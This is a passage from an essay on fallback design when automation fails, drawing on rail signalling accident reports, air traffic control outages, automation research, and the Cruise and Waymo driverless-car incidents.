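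3. The signaller gives the driver permission to pass the signal and explains how far the train may go. They also instruct the driver to approach any controlled crossing at caution and check that it is safe.
4. The driver repeats the instruction back.
5. The driver proceeds slowly enough to stop short of any obstruction, even if the line looks clear.

This procedure keeps trains moving but removes the interlocking's protection. The interlocking may still detect an open crossing and hold the signal at red, but the driver now has permission to ignore the signal.

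Suppose, for illustration, that a signaller forgets an open crossing once in 1,000 trains, and the interlocking fails to detect it once in a million. If the two failures are independent, both will happen together about once in a billion trains. When the signaller authorises a train past the red signal, the chance of sending it towards an open crossing rises to one in 1,000, and the driver is the only remaining safeguard.

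A signal held at red because of a fault can look exactly like one held at red because of a real danger. The signaller has to work out which it is, often while a train is waiting.

### The Redcar collision

A signaller at Redcar, in north-east England, got this wrong on 1 May 2024. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) describes the events in *Passenger train collision with a road vehicle at Redcar level crossing* (2025).

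The signaller controlled two crossings protected by the same signal. After a train passed at 09:10, the signaller opened Redcar crossing to clear a queue of traffic but left the other crossing, Church Lane, closed. A colleague then phoned to ask for a contact number. By the time the next train approached, the signaller had forgotten that Redcar crossing was open.

The interlocking correctly prevented the signal from clearing. A red lamp on the signaller's panel would normally have shown that the signal was still at danger, but its bulb had failed. With both the red and green lamps dark, the signaller concluded that the signalling was faulty and telephoned the control office to report it.

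The driver called at 09:20 to report that the train had stopped at the signal. The signaller asked what colour it was, and the driver said it was red. The signaller then authorised the driver to pass it without checking Redcar crossing. The train hit a car there at 23 mph, and the car's driver suffered broken ribs and bruising.

This was mode confusion, because the signaller believed the interlocking had failed when the only fault was a bulb. Human judgement was supposed to replace missing protection, but the signaller used it to override protection that was working.

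Several things made the mistake easier. A video screen showed that Church Lane was closed, which may have supported the signaller's belief that both crossings were. The signaller had to walk to a window at the end of the signal box to see Redcar crossing. Small lamps on the panel showed its status, but signallers didn't routinely check them. The signaller also had route cards but saw no need for them, because almost every train made this movement.

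The driver could have prevented the collision but didn't know there was reason for concern. The signaller had told the driver to check Church Lane but had not mentioned Redcar. The driver took this to mean Redcar was closed, and accelerated to 30 mph before slowing for the station. Redcar's gates slide sideways and are not visible from a distance when open. RAIB estimates that the train might have needed to approach at walking pace for the driver to check them. The signaller's mistake also made the driver less careful, so the two human safeguards were not independent.

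As a defender of human fallback could fairly point out, the signaller broke the rules. The procedure required checking the crossing, which would have taken a short walk. The railway had already tried to improve this signaller's performance. In September 2022, at another signal box, the signaller had authorised a train to pass a signal at danger without confirming that the line was clear. Managers responded with support plans and further tests. After a different error in October 2023, they took the signaller off duty for retraining until January 2024. The signaller passed the assessments, and the collision happened less than four months later.

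Automatic overrun protection would probably have worked better. It switches on the road's warning lights if a train approaches an open crossing, and RAIB found that it would almost certainly have stopped the car driver from entering. Redcar did not have it, and a review of 161 crossings in the same part of the network found 36 without it. The protection works even after a person has overridden the signal, so a railway can allow human judgement without depending on it completely.

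### The Bognor Regis derailment

The signaller at Redcar doubted equipment that was working, while a signaller at Bognor Regis, on the south coast of England, trusted a misleading indication.

*Passenger train derailment at Bognor Regis station, West Sussex, 22 October 2020* (2020) traces the accident to a failed battery. Without it, the electric motors had too little power to move two sets of points fully into position. The interlocking held the signals at red, and the signaller authorised two trains to pass them. The first went into a siding instead of its platform and damaged a set of points. The second, carrying about 12 passengers, derailed at about 5 mph because the points had stopped partway. Nobody was hurt.

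This signaller did check, repeatedly consulting a locally produced sheet in the signal box that listed the correct lever positions for each movement. Every lever was in the right place. But engineers had fitted motors to these formerly mechanical points between 2009 and 2012, so the levers now showed only that the signaller had commanded the points to move. Separate indicators showed whether the points had moved. Those indicators were probably blank, and the signaller didn't notice.

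The signaller was probably also tired. They had agreed the evening before to cover an early shift, went to bed at around 22:00, woke at 03:50 and started work at 04:30. The second train was already late, and the calls to authorise the first train had added to the signaller's workload.

A signaller at Knaresborough, in northern England, had misread a lever in the same way in 2015, and a train derailed there too. Both signallers were covering for a shortage of staff, and the one at Knaresborough worked in signal boxes infrequently. When an organisation relies on people as its fallback, the person on duty when the system fails may not be the expert its managers expected.

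### Signallers' decisions more generally

Accident reports describe the occasions when people failed and leave out the many when they kept trains safe, as RAIB's *Class investigation into factors affecting safety-critical human performance in signalling operations* (2020) acknowledges. It cites general figures showing that signallers perform typical tasks correctly more than 99% of the time, but adds that outside factors can multiply the chance of error many times. A tenfold increase, for example, would turn one error in 100 into one in 10.

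RAIB examined 39 investigation reports and 298 incident log entries, then observed and interviewed signallers at four locations. In the investigation reports, the most common factor was experiential knowledge, the informal understanding that experienced signallers have and newer ones often lack. It came up 18 times, ahead of equipment design (15) and workload (14). Earlier research by Network Rail, which runs the national network, suggested that written instructions contain only about half of what signallers know about their work.

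Experienced signallers know things that no designer has put into a program, which supports letting them take over. But if half of this knowledge is unwritten, a railway cannot assume that every replacement signaller has it.

In two of RAIB's cases, a failure drew attention away from something else. In 2015, a signaller in Lincolnshire who was dealing with an equipment failure affecting one level crossing forgot to lower the barriers at another, two miles away, before letting a train past a red signal. The train crossed before the barriers were fully down.

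In 2017, a broken-down freight train at Heaton Norris, near Stockport, kept two signals at red. The signaller, under growing pressure, authorised two passenger trains to pass them, although the points would send one into the other's path. One driver saw the points and stopped in time. The other train went through the points at 30 mph and narrowly missed the first. Human error caused the near miss, and an alert driver helped prevent a collision.

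Despite these cases, railways should sometimes let people override an interlocking. Otherwise trains would wait behind every broken lamp or failed detector, and passengers stuck on a stationary train face dangers too. But the override procedure relies on careful checking when the signaller is busiest and most eager to get trains moving again.

### The FAA's new tool

SMART, the FAA's planning tool, also leaves the decisions to people. It entered limited use around Washington, D.C., on 21 September 2026. According to *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026), SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic flow and controller staffing. It forecasts where traffic may exceed capacity hours or days later and recommends changes to schedules and routes. According to the FAA's *SMART One Pager*, the tool updates its forecasts and recommendations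 through the day.

FAA staff must review these recommendations, but little is publicly known about how the staff would work without SMART. The published descriptions mostly cover what SMART adds and who approves its advice. Reviewing a recommendation also takes different skills from producing one. A traffic manager might be good at spotting a poor route proposed by SMART but slow to design a national plan without it.

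The older systems may make this easier, because the FAA describes SMART as an addition to them. However, the US Department of Transportation has also announced new flow-management software for the FAA's national command centre, to replace a decades-old system. If staff lose both the AI and the tools they used before it, their earlier experience will be less useful. The FAA could help by publishing how long its managers can work without the new tools, at what traffic level, and how often they practise doing so.

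### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people may be poorly placed to take over from a machine. Designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts that are too difficult to automate, including dealing with failures. They also ask people to watch the machine, although people are bad at watching for rare events.

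Physical skills fade without use, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom need. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what is happening, which they normally build up by controlling the process themselves, so someone who takes over suddenly has to act before they have that picture. And they will usually take over because something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than before.

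Bainbridge also saw that the problem could take a generation to appear. The first people to supervise an automated system often learned to do the job by hand, and the system benefits from skills that their successors never learn. The controllers in the NASA interviews had up to 35 years' experience and presumably learned the job with much less automation than their successors. Their ability to cope is therefore weak evidence about controllers who start their careers with AI.

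She concluded that the most reliable automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice. Better AI may therefore not reduce the need for skilled staff.

Signallers already face some of these problems with conventional software. Automatic route setting uses the timetable to set routes for trains, so one signaller can manage far more traffic. RAIB found that it can also leave signallers feeling detached from the work and give them little feedback about its decisions. When the timetable data are wrong, signallers have to intervene, which adds to their workload. Some signallers put software blocks on signals to stop the system from setting certain routes.

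The extra traffic creates a further problem, which Edwards and Lee raise for air traffic control in *Towards Designing Graceful Degradation into Trajectory Based Operations*. Suppose a controller can safely handle 15 aircraft alone and 22 with an automated tool. If the tool fails when there are 20 on the screen, the controller has five too many, even if their skills are as good as ever. Practice can keep the unaided limit at 15 but probably cannot raise it to 20. One of the retired controllers had the same worry and asked whether anyone could keep up with the radio and telephone calls once the automation stopped.

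### Experiments on automation failure

Bainbridge argues persuasively but does not measure the size of the effect. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey tried to measure it in *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much of the task the automation did, then examined how people's performance changed.

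As the automation did more, people performed better in normal operation and generally had less work to do. When it failed, those who had relied on more automation performed worse and tended to understand the situation less well. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

The harm was most likely to appear when automation went from helping people interpret information to helping them choose an action. SMART does both, since it forecasts congestion and recommends what to do about it. On this evidence, staff would cope better with losing the forecasts than the recommendations, although none of the experiments tested a system like SMART.

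The experiments mostly used simplified tasks in laboratories, and participants had little time to become skilled or to lose their skills. The results are therefore better evidence about people losing track of the situation than about skills fading over several years. The experiments also compare people whose automation has failed with people who had less of it to begin with. A system with more automation could still be safer overall if failures are rare and its everyday benefits are large.

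Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether the effect exists in real workplaces. Their paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), tested licensed nuclear plant operators in a realistic control-room simulator with different levels of automation. It did not find the trade-off that the meta-analysis predicted. Professional operators have years of training, detailed procedures and colleagues to help them, so they plausibly cope better than laboratory volunteers.

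Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). They argued that the type of automation was unsuitable for testing the prediction, that the study had no measure of routine performance, and that it might have had too few participants to detect an effect. They also pointed out that some of the operators' own ratings fit the prediction.

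These objections are serious, and a null result from a small study cannot outweigh 18 experiments. But Jamieson and Skraaning have a good point about where the evidence comes from. It would be a mistake to assume that an effect measured in a laboratory will be the same size for an experienced control-room crew, though its direction seems more likely to hold.

### Colonoscopy after exposure to AI

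*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025) addresses more directly what happens when people lose AI they have become used to. Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that, at the end of 2021, introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the video while the doctor examines the patient's bowel. The centres then used the AI for some examinations and not others, depending on the date.

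The researchers looked only at whether doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, when working without the AI. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

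If the AI caused this drop, doctors who had examined thousands of patients became noticeably worse within only three months. They might have started to search less carefully because they expected the AI to point things out, which would be a change of habit more than a loss of skill.

The AI may not have been the whole cause of the decline. The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to be exposed to AI. Total examinations at the centres, with and without AI, also rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so doctors may have had less time to search. The patients may have differed too, although the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for several characteristics.

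The results with AI add to the doubt. In the second period, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the unaided rate from before AI was introduced. Randomised trials have generally found that this kind of AI increases detection. Unless the doctors had become worse even with its help, something else had probably changed, such as the workload or the mix of patients.

The study is still an important warning because it measured professionals doing real work without an AI they had recently used. A stronger study would assign some doctors to use AI and others not to, then test both groups without it several months later. It would also test whether regular practice without AI prevents a decline.

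### Practice without automation

Airline pilots provide some of the best evidence on which skills need practice. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues asked 16 pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

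*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual approach in a simulator and found clearer differences in hand-flying. Recent practice predicted how precisely they flew better than total experience did. The two studies' findings are compatible, since a pilot can fly less precisely than a colleague and still fly acceptably. Neither study suggests that a long career makes up for a lack of recent practice.

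For an air traffic controller or signaller, most of the job is the kind of thinking that gave Casner's pilots trouble. Switching off the AI on a quiet afternoon may therefore be too easy a test. Staff also need to practise, with a realistic amount of traffic, recognising a failure, working out which information they can still trust, and planning what to do. At Redcar, the signaller knew how to close the crossing but needed to work out why the signal had stayed red.

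Simulators let staff practise without putting anyone at risk. RAIB cites research showing that simulation can help people gain experience more quickly, and in 2009 it recommended that Network Rail use simulators more to prepare staff for rare situations. In its 2020 review, RAIB found that some of the larger signalling centres had simulators but tended to use them only for new signallers and those on development plans. Experienced signallers, whom the railway relies on most when equipment fails, got little practice in them.

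The retired controllers valued refresher training, which some received before each rainy season, but one said getting the timing back took real bad weather. Edwards and Lee found that controllers learned most of their methods for coping with failures through work rather than formal training. As equipment becomes more reliable, new controllers will have fewer chances to learn this way, so their employers will need to deliberately provide more of that experience. It is still unclear how much practice is enough, and the amount probably differs between a doctor searching a video image and a controller managing twenty aircraft.

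## Third view: the system should stop or carry less traffic

The best argument for stopping as a fallback is that it doesn't rely on skills that may have faded, or on a backup controller capable of finishing the journey. While a train stands at a red signal, the driver can telephone, the signaller can read the route card, and an engineer can inspect the equipment.

Carrying less traffic has the same advantage to a lesser degree. The controller who could handle 15 aircraft alone was in trouble because 20 were on the screen when the tool failed. If managers had capped the number at 15, the same failure would have been an inconvenience.

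A stop is also hard to miss, though people may misread the reason for it, as the signaller at Redcar did.

### Why trains stop when equipment fails

Railways wire their signals to stop trains when equipment fails. In a common design, an electric current runs through the rails and holds a relay closed, and the signal can let a train proceed only while the relay stays closed. A train on that stretch of track diverts the current, so the relay opens and the signal turns red. A broken wire or a dead battery has the same effect, so designers don't have to predict every fault that cuts the current. But rust or fallen leaves can insulate the wheels from the rails, in which case the current keeps holding the relay closed and the circuit fails to detect the train.

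Drivers follow the same principle. In Britain, they treat an unlit signal as red. On lines with signalling inside the cab, the train receives a movement authority, which is permission to travel as far as a stated point. If no new authority arrives, the train stops at that point.

The rule works well on railways because the signalling protects a stopped train by holding back the trains behind it. Road vehicles have no such protection, and aircraft can't stop in flight.

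### What air traffic control does instead

A controller can have an airliner circle, but must still keep it separated from other aircraft, and the airliner will run out of fuel. Air traffic control therefore reduces traffic instead of stopping it.

One way to carry less traffic is to increase the spacing between aircraft, as Zurich's rules required in 2002 while its radar system was in a fallback mode. With radar, controllers commonly keep high-altitude aircraft 5 nautical miles apart. Without it, they may need ten minutes between two aircraft on the same route at the same height, which is 80 nautical miles at 480 knots. At that spacing, a stretch of route that had room for sixteen aircraft has room for one.

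Another way is to limit the flow into an area. Suppose 80 aircraft an hour enter a sector and each takes 15 minutes to cross it. The sector then holds 80 × 0.25 = 20 aircraft. Cutting the flow to 60 an hour reduces this to 15 aircraft, but the reduction takes 15 minutes because the aircraft already inside have to leave. Refusing all new arrivals reduces the count to 15 in under four minutes, but a neighbouring controller may have to take the aircraft that are turned away. A flow limit therefore works much better if it is imposed before a failure than after one.

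Britain restricted air traffic when its flight-data system failed in 2023. Limiting traffic can also protect staff when their equipment is working. The FAA (2025) announced a temporary 10% cut in flights at 40 busy American airports during a government shutdown, when controllers were working without pay and reports of strain were increasing.

A ground stop, the most drastic of these measures, keeps aircraft from taking off but lets those already flying continue. It can cover one airline or one region. *JetBlue flights to resume after request for ground stop, FAA says* (ABC News, 2026) reports that JetBlue asked for a stop during a brief outage of its own system. *An FAA Equipment Outage and Northeast Storms Grounded Over 1,000 US Flights* (De Vries, 2026) describes how the FAA briefly halted flights into and out of the airspace run by its Minneapolis centre in August 2026, after telecommunications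 equipment failed.

### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

The router failure in November left controllers with unreliable radios and radar and led to the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The FAA's AI planning tool was in use across the country by then, but none of the official explanations involves AI.

The trouble began with routine work to replace copper wire with optical fibre. NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports the testimony of Bryan Bedford, who runs the FAA. A technician from L3Harris, the contractor that maintains the network, tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. The technician returned on 13 November, unaware that a fault in the main fibre line prevented the router from being set up properly. Bedford said the technician forced the change through, which set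 off a cascade on a backup copper line that flooded the network with signals.

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy put the flood at more than 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, as quoted by Bohrer and D'Innocenzio (2026) in *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights thousands of miles away*. Older equipment couldn't handle the load. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that the instability spread to 17 of the FAA's 22 high-altitude traffic centres at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. The FAA lifted the ground stop at 8:15 p.m. It counted about 12,462 cancelled flights but said the stop did not directly cause all of them.

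The parties still disagree about blame. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the change to fibre. The router's maker believes the device worked as the installer had configured it. Duffy told senators that L3Harris had configured the router wrongly and that network monitoring was inadequate, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). His department then asked its inspector general to investigate the contractor. These explanations could all be partly right. Officials said technicians had installed the same kind of device at least 68 times before without trouble (Funk, *FAA leader to face Congress*, 2026), so the fault probably needed an unusual combination of conditions.

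Medical flights, life-saving cargo and law enforcement could still fly, so NPR's description of the result as a complete shutdown is too strong. The FAA also did not lose all radar or telecommunications, according to Duffy's timeline, which McClallen (2026) reproduces in *Nationwide Ground Stop Lifted After Hours-Long Freeze on US Airspace*. *Explained*, Airways magazine's guide to the network, describes how a network fault can keep radar data from reaching a controller even though the radar itself is working.

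Much less is public about the backups. Funk reports that the intermittent signals affected controllers' primary and backup lines at times. This doesn't establish whether the backup radios themselves failed, or how long any one centre had neither primary nor backup. KIRO 7's *How can the FAA still communicate with planes during a ground stop?* (2026) lists voice radio, text messages and emergency frequencies as possible ways to reach an aircraft. On the day, the FAA had not said which ones controllers were using.

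Traffic took hours to fall after the stop. By Duffy's figures, more than 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the trouble began and fewer than 400 at 8 p.m., a drop of roughly 700 an hour. Skilled controllers were still needed, because for most of the afternoon they were handling a great many flights with equipment they couldn't fully trust.

Nobody can know whether the stop prevented a collision. There were no reported accidents, and an aviation expert interviewed for WSB-TV's *FAA outage traced to aging copper-wire switch* (2026) credited the training of pilots and controllers with getting the aircraft down. Duffy said that nobody had been in danger, but he was also asking Congress for $50 billion to replace the old equipment, and had reasons to present the system as both safe and close to breaking. The decision still seems right, because officials didn't know what was wrong or whether it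 would spread, and every new departure would have put another aircraft at risk.

The restart was also more careful than that of the solar telescope, which returns to full operation after one successful call. The network stabilized once L3Harris blocked the two sites that seemed to be the source of the flood, El Dorado and Amarillo, Texas. The FAA also switched off the function involved on more than 60 similar routers.

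### The minimal risk condition for automated vehicles

A self-driving car can stop, but how safe that is depends on where it stops. Standard J3016 (2021), from the engineering body SAE International, defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. "Minimal" means the lowest risk the vehicle can reach, which may still be high. Some automated cars can ask a person to take over first, but a car designed to drive with nobody at the wheel has to reach this condition by itself.

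Even an emergency stop requires a lot of working equipment. United Nations Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves on motorways while a driver stays available. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it turns on its hazard lights and starts a gentle stop, braking at no more than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, it covers about 360 m in those ten seconds and another 160 m while braking. Its steering, brakes and sensors therefore have to keep working for about half a kilometre after the request.

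Designers usually prefer a stop away from traffic, and settle for something worse if the car can no longer manage that:

| Where the car stops | What it needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| A depot or parking place | Nearly all its normal functions | It drives a long way with a fault |
| The kerb or hard shoulder | Steering, brakes and a view of the next lane | The manoeuvre itself |
| Its own lane, following any bend | Steering, brakes and lane position | Traffic from behind |
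| Straight ahead | Brakes | Leaving the lane on a bend |

This order isn't right in every case. The total risk of a stopping option is roughly

risk = M + r × t,

where M is the risk of the manoeuvre, r is the risk for each minute the car then stands there, and t is the number of minutes until somebody moves it. Suppose that, on some scale, stopping in the lane has M = 1 and r = 0.5, while pulling over has M = 4 and r = 0.05. The two are equal when t is 3/0.45, or about 7 minutes. If help will arrive sooner, the car should stay in its lane. If help will take half an hour, pulling over is much better, at 5.5 against 16.

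The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a fixed ranking is incomplete. M depends on what is around or under the car, and t depends on how many other cars need help.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph before its final stop.

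According to the recall report Cruise filed with the US road safety regulator that November, the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The car was designed to move out of traffic after some side impacts, so that it wouldn't block the road or get hit again, but it should have stayed where it was after a frontal collision with a person.

The engineering consultancy Exponent, which examined the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that one of the car's cameras had the pedestrian's legs in view. The software detected them briefly but did not track them. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

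The lesson of this case is that a car that has hit something it can't identify should stay put until a person has checked. If the Cruise car had stayed still, the pedestrian would not have been dragged. That could be taken as support for stopping in general, but Cruise's designers also thought they were choosing the safest stop. They had assumed that M, in the terms used above, was small, and with a person under the car it was enormous. Staying put will sometimes leave an undamaged car blocking a lane, which is acceptable for a rare event. Cruise changed its software and reported that the new version would have kept the car stationary.

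### San Francisco's power cut

Staying put is a worse policy if hundreds of cars do it together. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo's driverless cars stalled in the streets.

Waymo explained three days later that its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but that they sometimes send staff a request to confirm this is right. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the outage, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service and had its cars pull over and park.

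Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 20 people each take 30 seconds to answer a car's request, so that together they answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, there is little waiting. At 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, and after half an hour 600 cars are waiting. The last of them will wait 15 minutes for an answer, a delay that a test with one car at one dark junction would not reveal.

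The fallback had a common-mode failure. One power cut affected all the cars, and the people who were supposed to help them could assist only a few at a time. The AI had not failed in the ordinary sense, since each car was operating cautiously, and Waymo had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller.

In its first account, Waymo was defending its own product. It gave the number of junctions that its cars crossed successfully but not the number of cars that blocked one. Its remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. That should reduce the queue, but the cars will also make more decisions on their own at dark junctions, where human drivers may behave unpredictably.

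### When a stop becomes dangerous

A safe stop can become dangerous if it lasts too long. In March 2018, signalling kept trains apart when they were stranded near Lewisham, in south-east London, but cold and frustrated passengers climbed down on to tracks that were still electrically live. A railway that relies on stopping trains therefore needs a way to get them to a platform, or to bring help to them, before passengers decide to leave. This is one reason signallers need a procedure for letting trains pass a red signal, despite its dangers.

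On roads, the people at risk may be outside the vehicle. A stopped car can delay an ambulance, whose crew may not know why the car stopped or how to move it. Operators can reduce this risk by giving emergency services a way to move the car and keeping enough staff nearby to collect it. Cars could also avoid stopping in junctions or outside fire stations, but only if the system triggers the stop while the car can still reach another place.

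Fleet operators should plan for how many cars a single cause could stop at once, because a power cut or a lost data connection can affect a whole district. If their staff can rescue ten cars an hour, a fault that stops 200 will leave some of them in the road for 20 hours. Operators could hire more staff, run fewer cars, or give each car enough independent equipment to reach a parking place without help.

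## Fourth view: the backup should run all the time

Code and procedures that run only in emergencies are usually the least tested parts of a system. Their first real use may come years after engineers wrote them, when something else has already broken. On the fourth view, the backup should share the daily work, or at least run in parallel with the main system, so that its faults appear during normal operation. The same reasoning supports giving staff regular practice.

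The engineer Jacob Gabrielson made this case in *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, a 2019 article from Amazon Web Services. Gabrielson distinguishes failover, in which another copy of a service does the work, from fallback, in which a different mechanism does it. Amazon almost never uses fallback.

Its main example dates from about 2001, when Amazon's website began to show shipping speeds. These came from a database that couldn't handle the site's traffic, so each web server had a cache, a local store of recent answers. If the cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, and the database locked up when every web server queried it at once. The whole website went down, and Amazon's warehouses worldwide stopped too because they needed the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have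 lost the shipping speeds.

Switching off one cache as a test would not have revealed the problem, because the database could cope with one extra server. And when a bug in rarely used code appears, the engineers who wrote it have probably forgotten how it works. Amazon therefore prefers to make the main system more reliable. Where a fallback is essential, AWS recommends running both methods continuously and treating them as equally valid, for example by choosing randomly between their answers.

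This is one company's experience, and nobody counts the fallbacks that worked unnoticed. Air traffic controllers also can't leave out an aircraft the way Amazon can leave a shipping speed off a page. But the point about testing applies at least as strongly to trains and aircraft, where an untested backup can do more damage.

### Hot, warm and cold standby

Engineers classify backups by how ready they are to take over. A cold standby is off or idle until somebody needs it, and then has to start up and load its data. A warm standby is already running but has only part of the main system's current data. A hot standby stays synchronized with the main system and can take over almost at once. Some designs split the live work between two machines all the time. Each machine then has to run at under half its capacity, or if one fails, the other will be overloaded.

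A cold standby is cheap, but it can break without anyone noticing. If hidden faults arise at rate λ and engineers test the backup every T days, the chance that it is broken when needed is roughly λT/2, because a fault goes undetected for half the interval on average. For a fault that arises once in ten years, that is about 5% with a yearly test and 0.1% with a weekly one.

A hot standby avoids most of this risk but is more exposed to common-mode failure. Suppose the main system and an identical backup each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, both will fail on about one day in a million. If a tenth of the main system's failures have a cause that also disables the backup, both will fail on about one day in 10,000, a hundred times as often. A third identical copy would barely help, since the shared cause would disable it too.

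### The Tsuen Wan line collision

Hong Kong's railway operator, MTR, wanted a third computer that would not fail from such shared causes. In 2015 it ordered new signalling for seven lines from a joint venture of Alstom and Thales. Such signalling normally has a main computer and a hot standby for each stretch of line. MTR also specified a warm standby to make the service more reliable, according to the Legislative Council's *Updated background brief on upgrading signalling system for railway lines* (2021). The supplier had not built such a system before.

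All three computers had the same hardware and software, but the third was in a different station with its own power supply. The contract also required the supplier to avoid common-mode failure. In June 2017 the supplier discovered that the third computer was receiving all of the main computer's data, so corrupted data that brought down the other two could bring it down as well.

The supplier changed the software the next month. The *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019), by EMSD, the government department that regulates railway safety, describes the new arrangement. The main computer still updated the third computer every tenth of a second but left out six kinds of data about routes. One of these, the conflict zone data, keeps two trains from entering the same crossover, a piece of track that links two lines. When the third computer took over, it should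 have rebuilt these data by combining information from trackside equipment with its own database.

MTR's investigation panel found three mistakes by the supplier, according to the Legislative Council's *2019年3月18日港鐵荃灣綫新信號系統測試事故* (2019). The supplier's design documents did not mention that the conflict zone data would be left out, so nobody planned a test for it. A programming error kept the third computer from rebuilding the data properly. The software also let the third computer take control without the data.

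On 18 March 2019, with no passengers on the line, MTR and the supplier rehearsed a rush-hour failure with 34 trains. At about 2:34 a.m. they switched off the main computer and then the hot standby. The third computer took over and, as expected, cancelled every route and stopped every train. A controller then began to restart the trains one by one.

At 2:41 the controller instructed a train at platform 2 of Central station to depart for Admiralty. At 2:43:53, while that train was still at the platform, the controller lifted a restriction on the order in which trains used the platforms, so that a waiting train could enter the empty platform 1. Eight seconds later the third computer cleared both trains to move, although their routes crossed. Both set off automatically. The driver of the incoming train saw the other one and applied the emergency brake, but too late to stop the incoming train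 from hitting the other's side at 19 km/h. Both drivers went to hospital, though the only injury was a grazed knee. The stretch between Admiralty and Central stayed closed for two days.

Everyone running the drill knew which computer was in charge because they had switched to it themselves, so a clearer announcement of the mode change would not have helped. They didn't know that this computer had stopped protecting the crossovers. EMSD's consultants concluded that nobody could reasonably have expected the controllers or drivers to do more.

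Engineers had tested the third computer several times since October 2018 and confirmed that it could take over. But the supplier had not used the third computer to repeat the simulations already completed for the shared software. That was a mistake, because the same program did a different job on that computer. The switching tests showed that it could run trains, but they would have exposed the missing protection only if two trains had happened to need the same crossover at the same time.

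Two MTR executives chaired the panel, which blamed the supplier. EMSD agreed about the software but added that MTR should have been more vigilant and relied less on the supplier. MTR's own independent safety assessor had warned in February that the chance of an unsafe incident was unacceptably high. However, the assessor was responsible for approving the system for passenger service, not for the drills.

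A backup that copies everything from the main system can inherit its fault, while one that copies less may lack something essential. Running the backup's own calculations all the time would ease this dilemma. The third computer could have built its conflict zone data every day while the main computer was still in charge, and engineers could have compared the two sets, where an empty table would have been obvious. The software could also have kept every train stopped until the data were complete, which would have caused little extra disruption because the switch had already stopped them all.

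MTR and the supplier chose a simpler option, agreeing not to use the third computer when the new signalling entered service, according to the Legislative Council's *Report of the Subcommittee on Matters Relating to Railways* (2021). The line changed over on 15 March 2026, and RTHK's *Minor issues, but new signalling system runs well* (2026) reports only minor problems, such as trains stopping slightly out of position. The Standard's *MTR Tsuen Wan Line new signaling system starts March 15* reports that MTR planned to keep the old signalling, which dates from 1996, as a backup for the initial period. It is probably a better backup than the third computer was, because it has different software and was in daily use for decades, but that advantage will fade the longer it goes unused.

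### Britain, December 2014

Two failures at NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider, show the other side of the dilemma. In both, the backup was ready to take over immediately but encountered the same fault.

*NATS System Failure 12 December 2014* (Walmsley, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) traces the earlier failure to code from the 1990s. A server that supplied controllers' workstations with flight data could handle 193 controller and supervisor roles, but one check wrongly used a limit of 151. The error did no harm until 11 December, when NATS added some military roles and the number in use reached 153.

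The next afternoon, someone accidentally put a workstation into "Watching Mode", an old training feature that controllers no longer needed. The server drew up a table of all 153 roles, the table failed the check, and the server shut down to avoid giving controllers wrong data. The backup then processed the same command and shut down too. If a hardware fault had stopped the main server, repeating the command would have been the right response.

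Controllers used manual methods to keep aircraft safely apart, while NATS stopped departures from London's airports and then from European airports whose flights would cross the affected airspace. The server was working again in about an hour, but the last restriction stayed in place until 8:30 p.m. Airlines cancelled about 150 flights, and NATS estimated that the disruption affected up to 230,000 passengers.

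Some of the disruption came from confusion about what had failed. The warnings on the controllers' screens were correct, but it took about 40 minutes to confirm that a second system, which processes flight data, was still working. In the meantime, supervisors seem to have restricted traffic more than they needed to.

### Britain, August 2023

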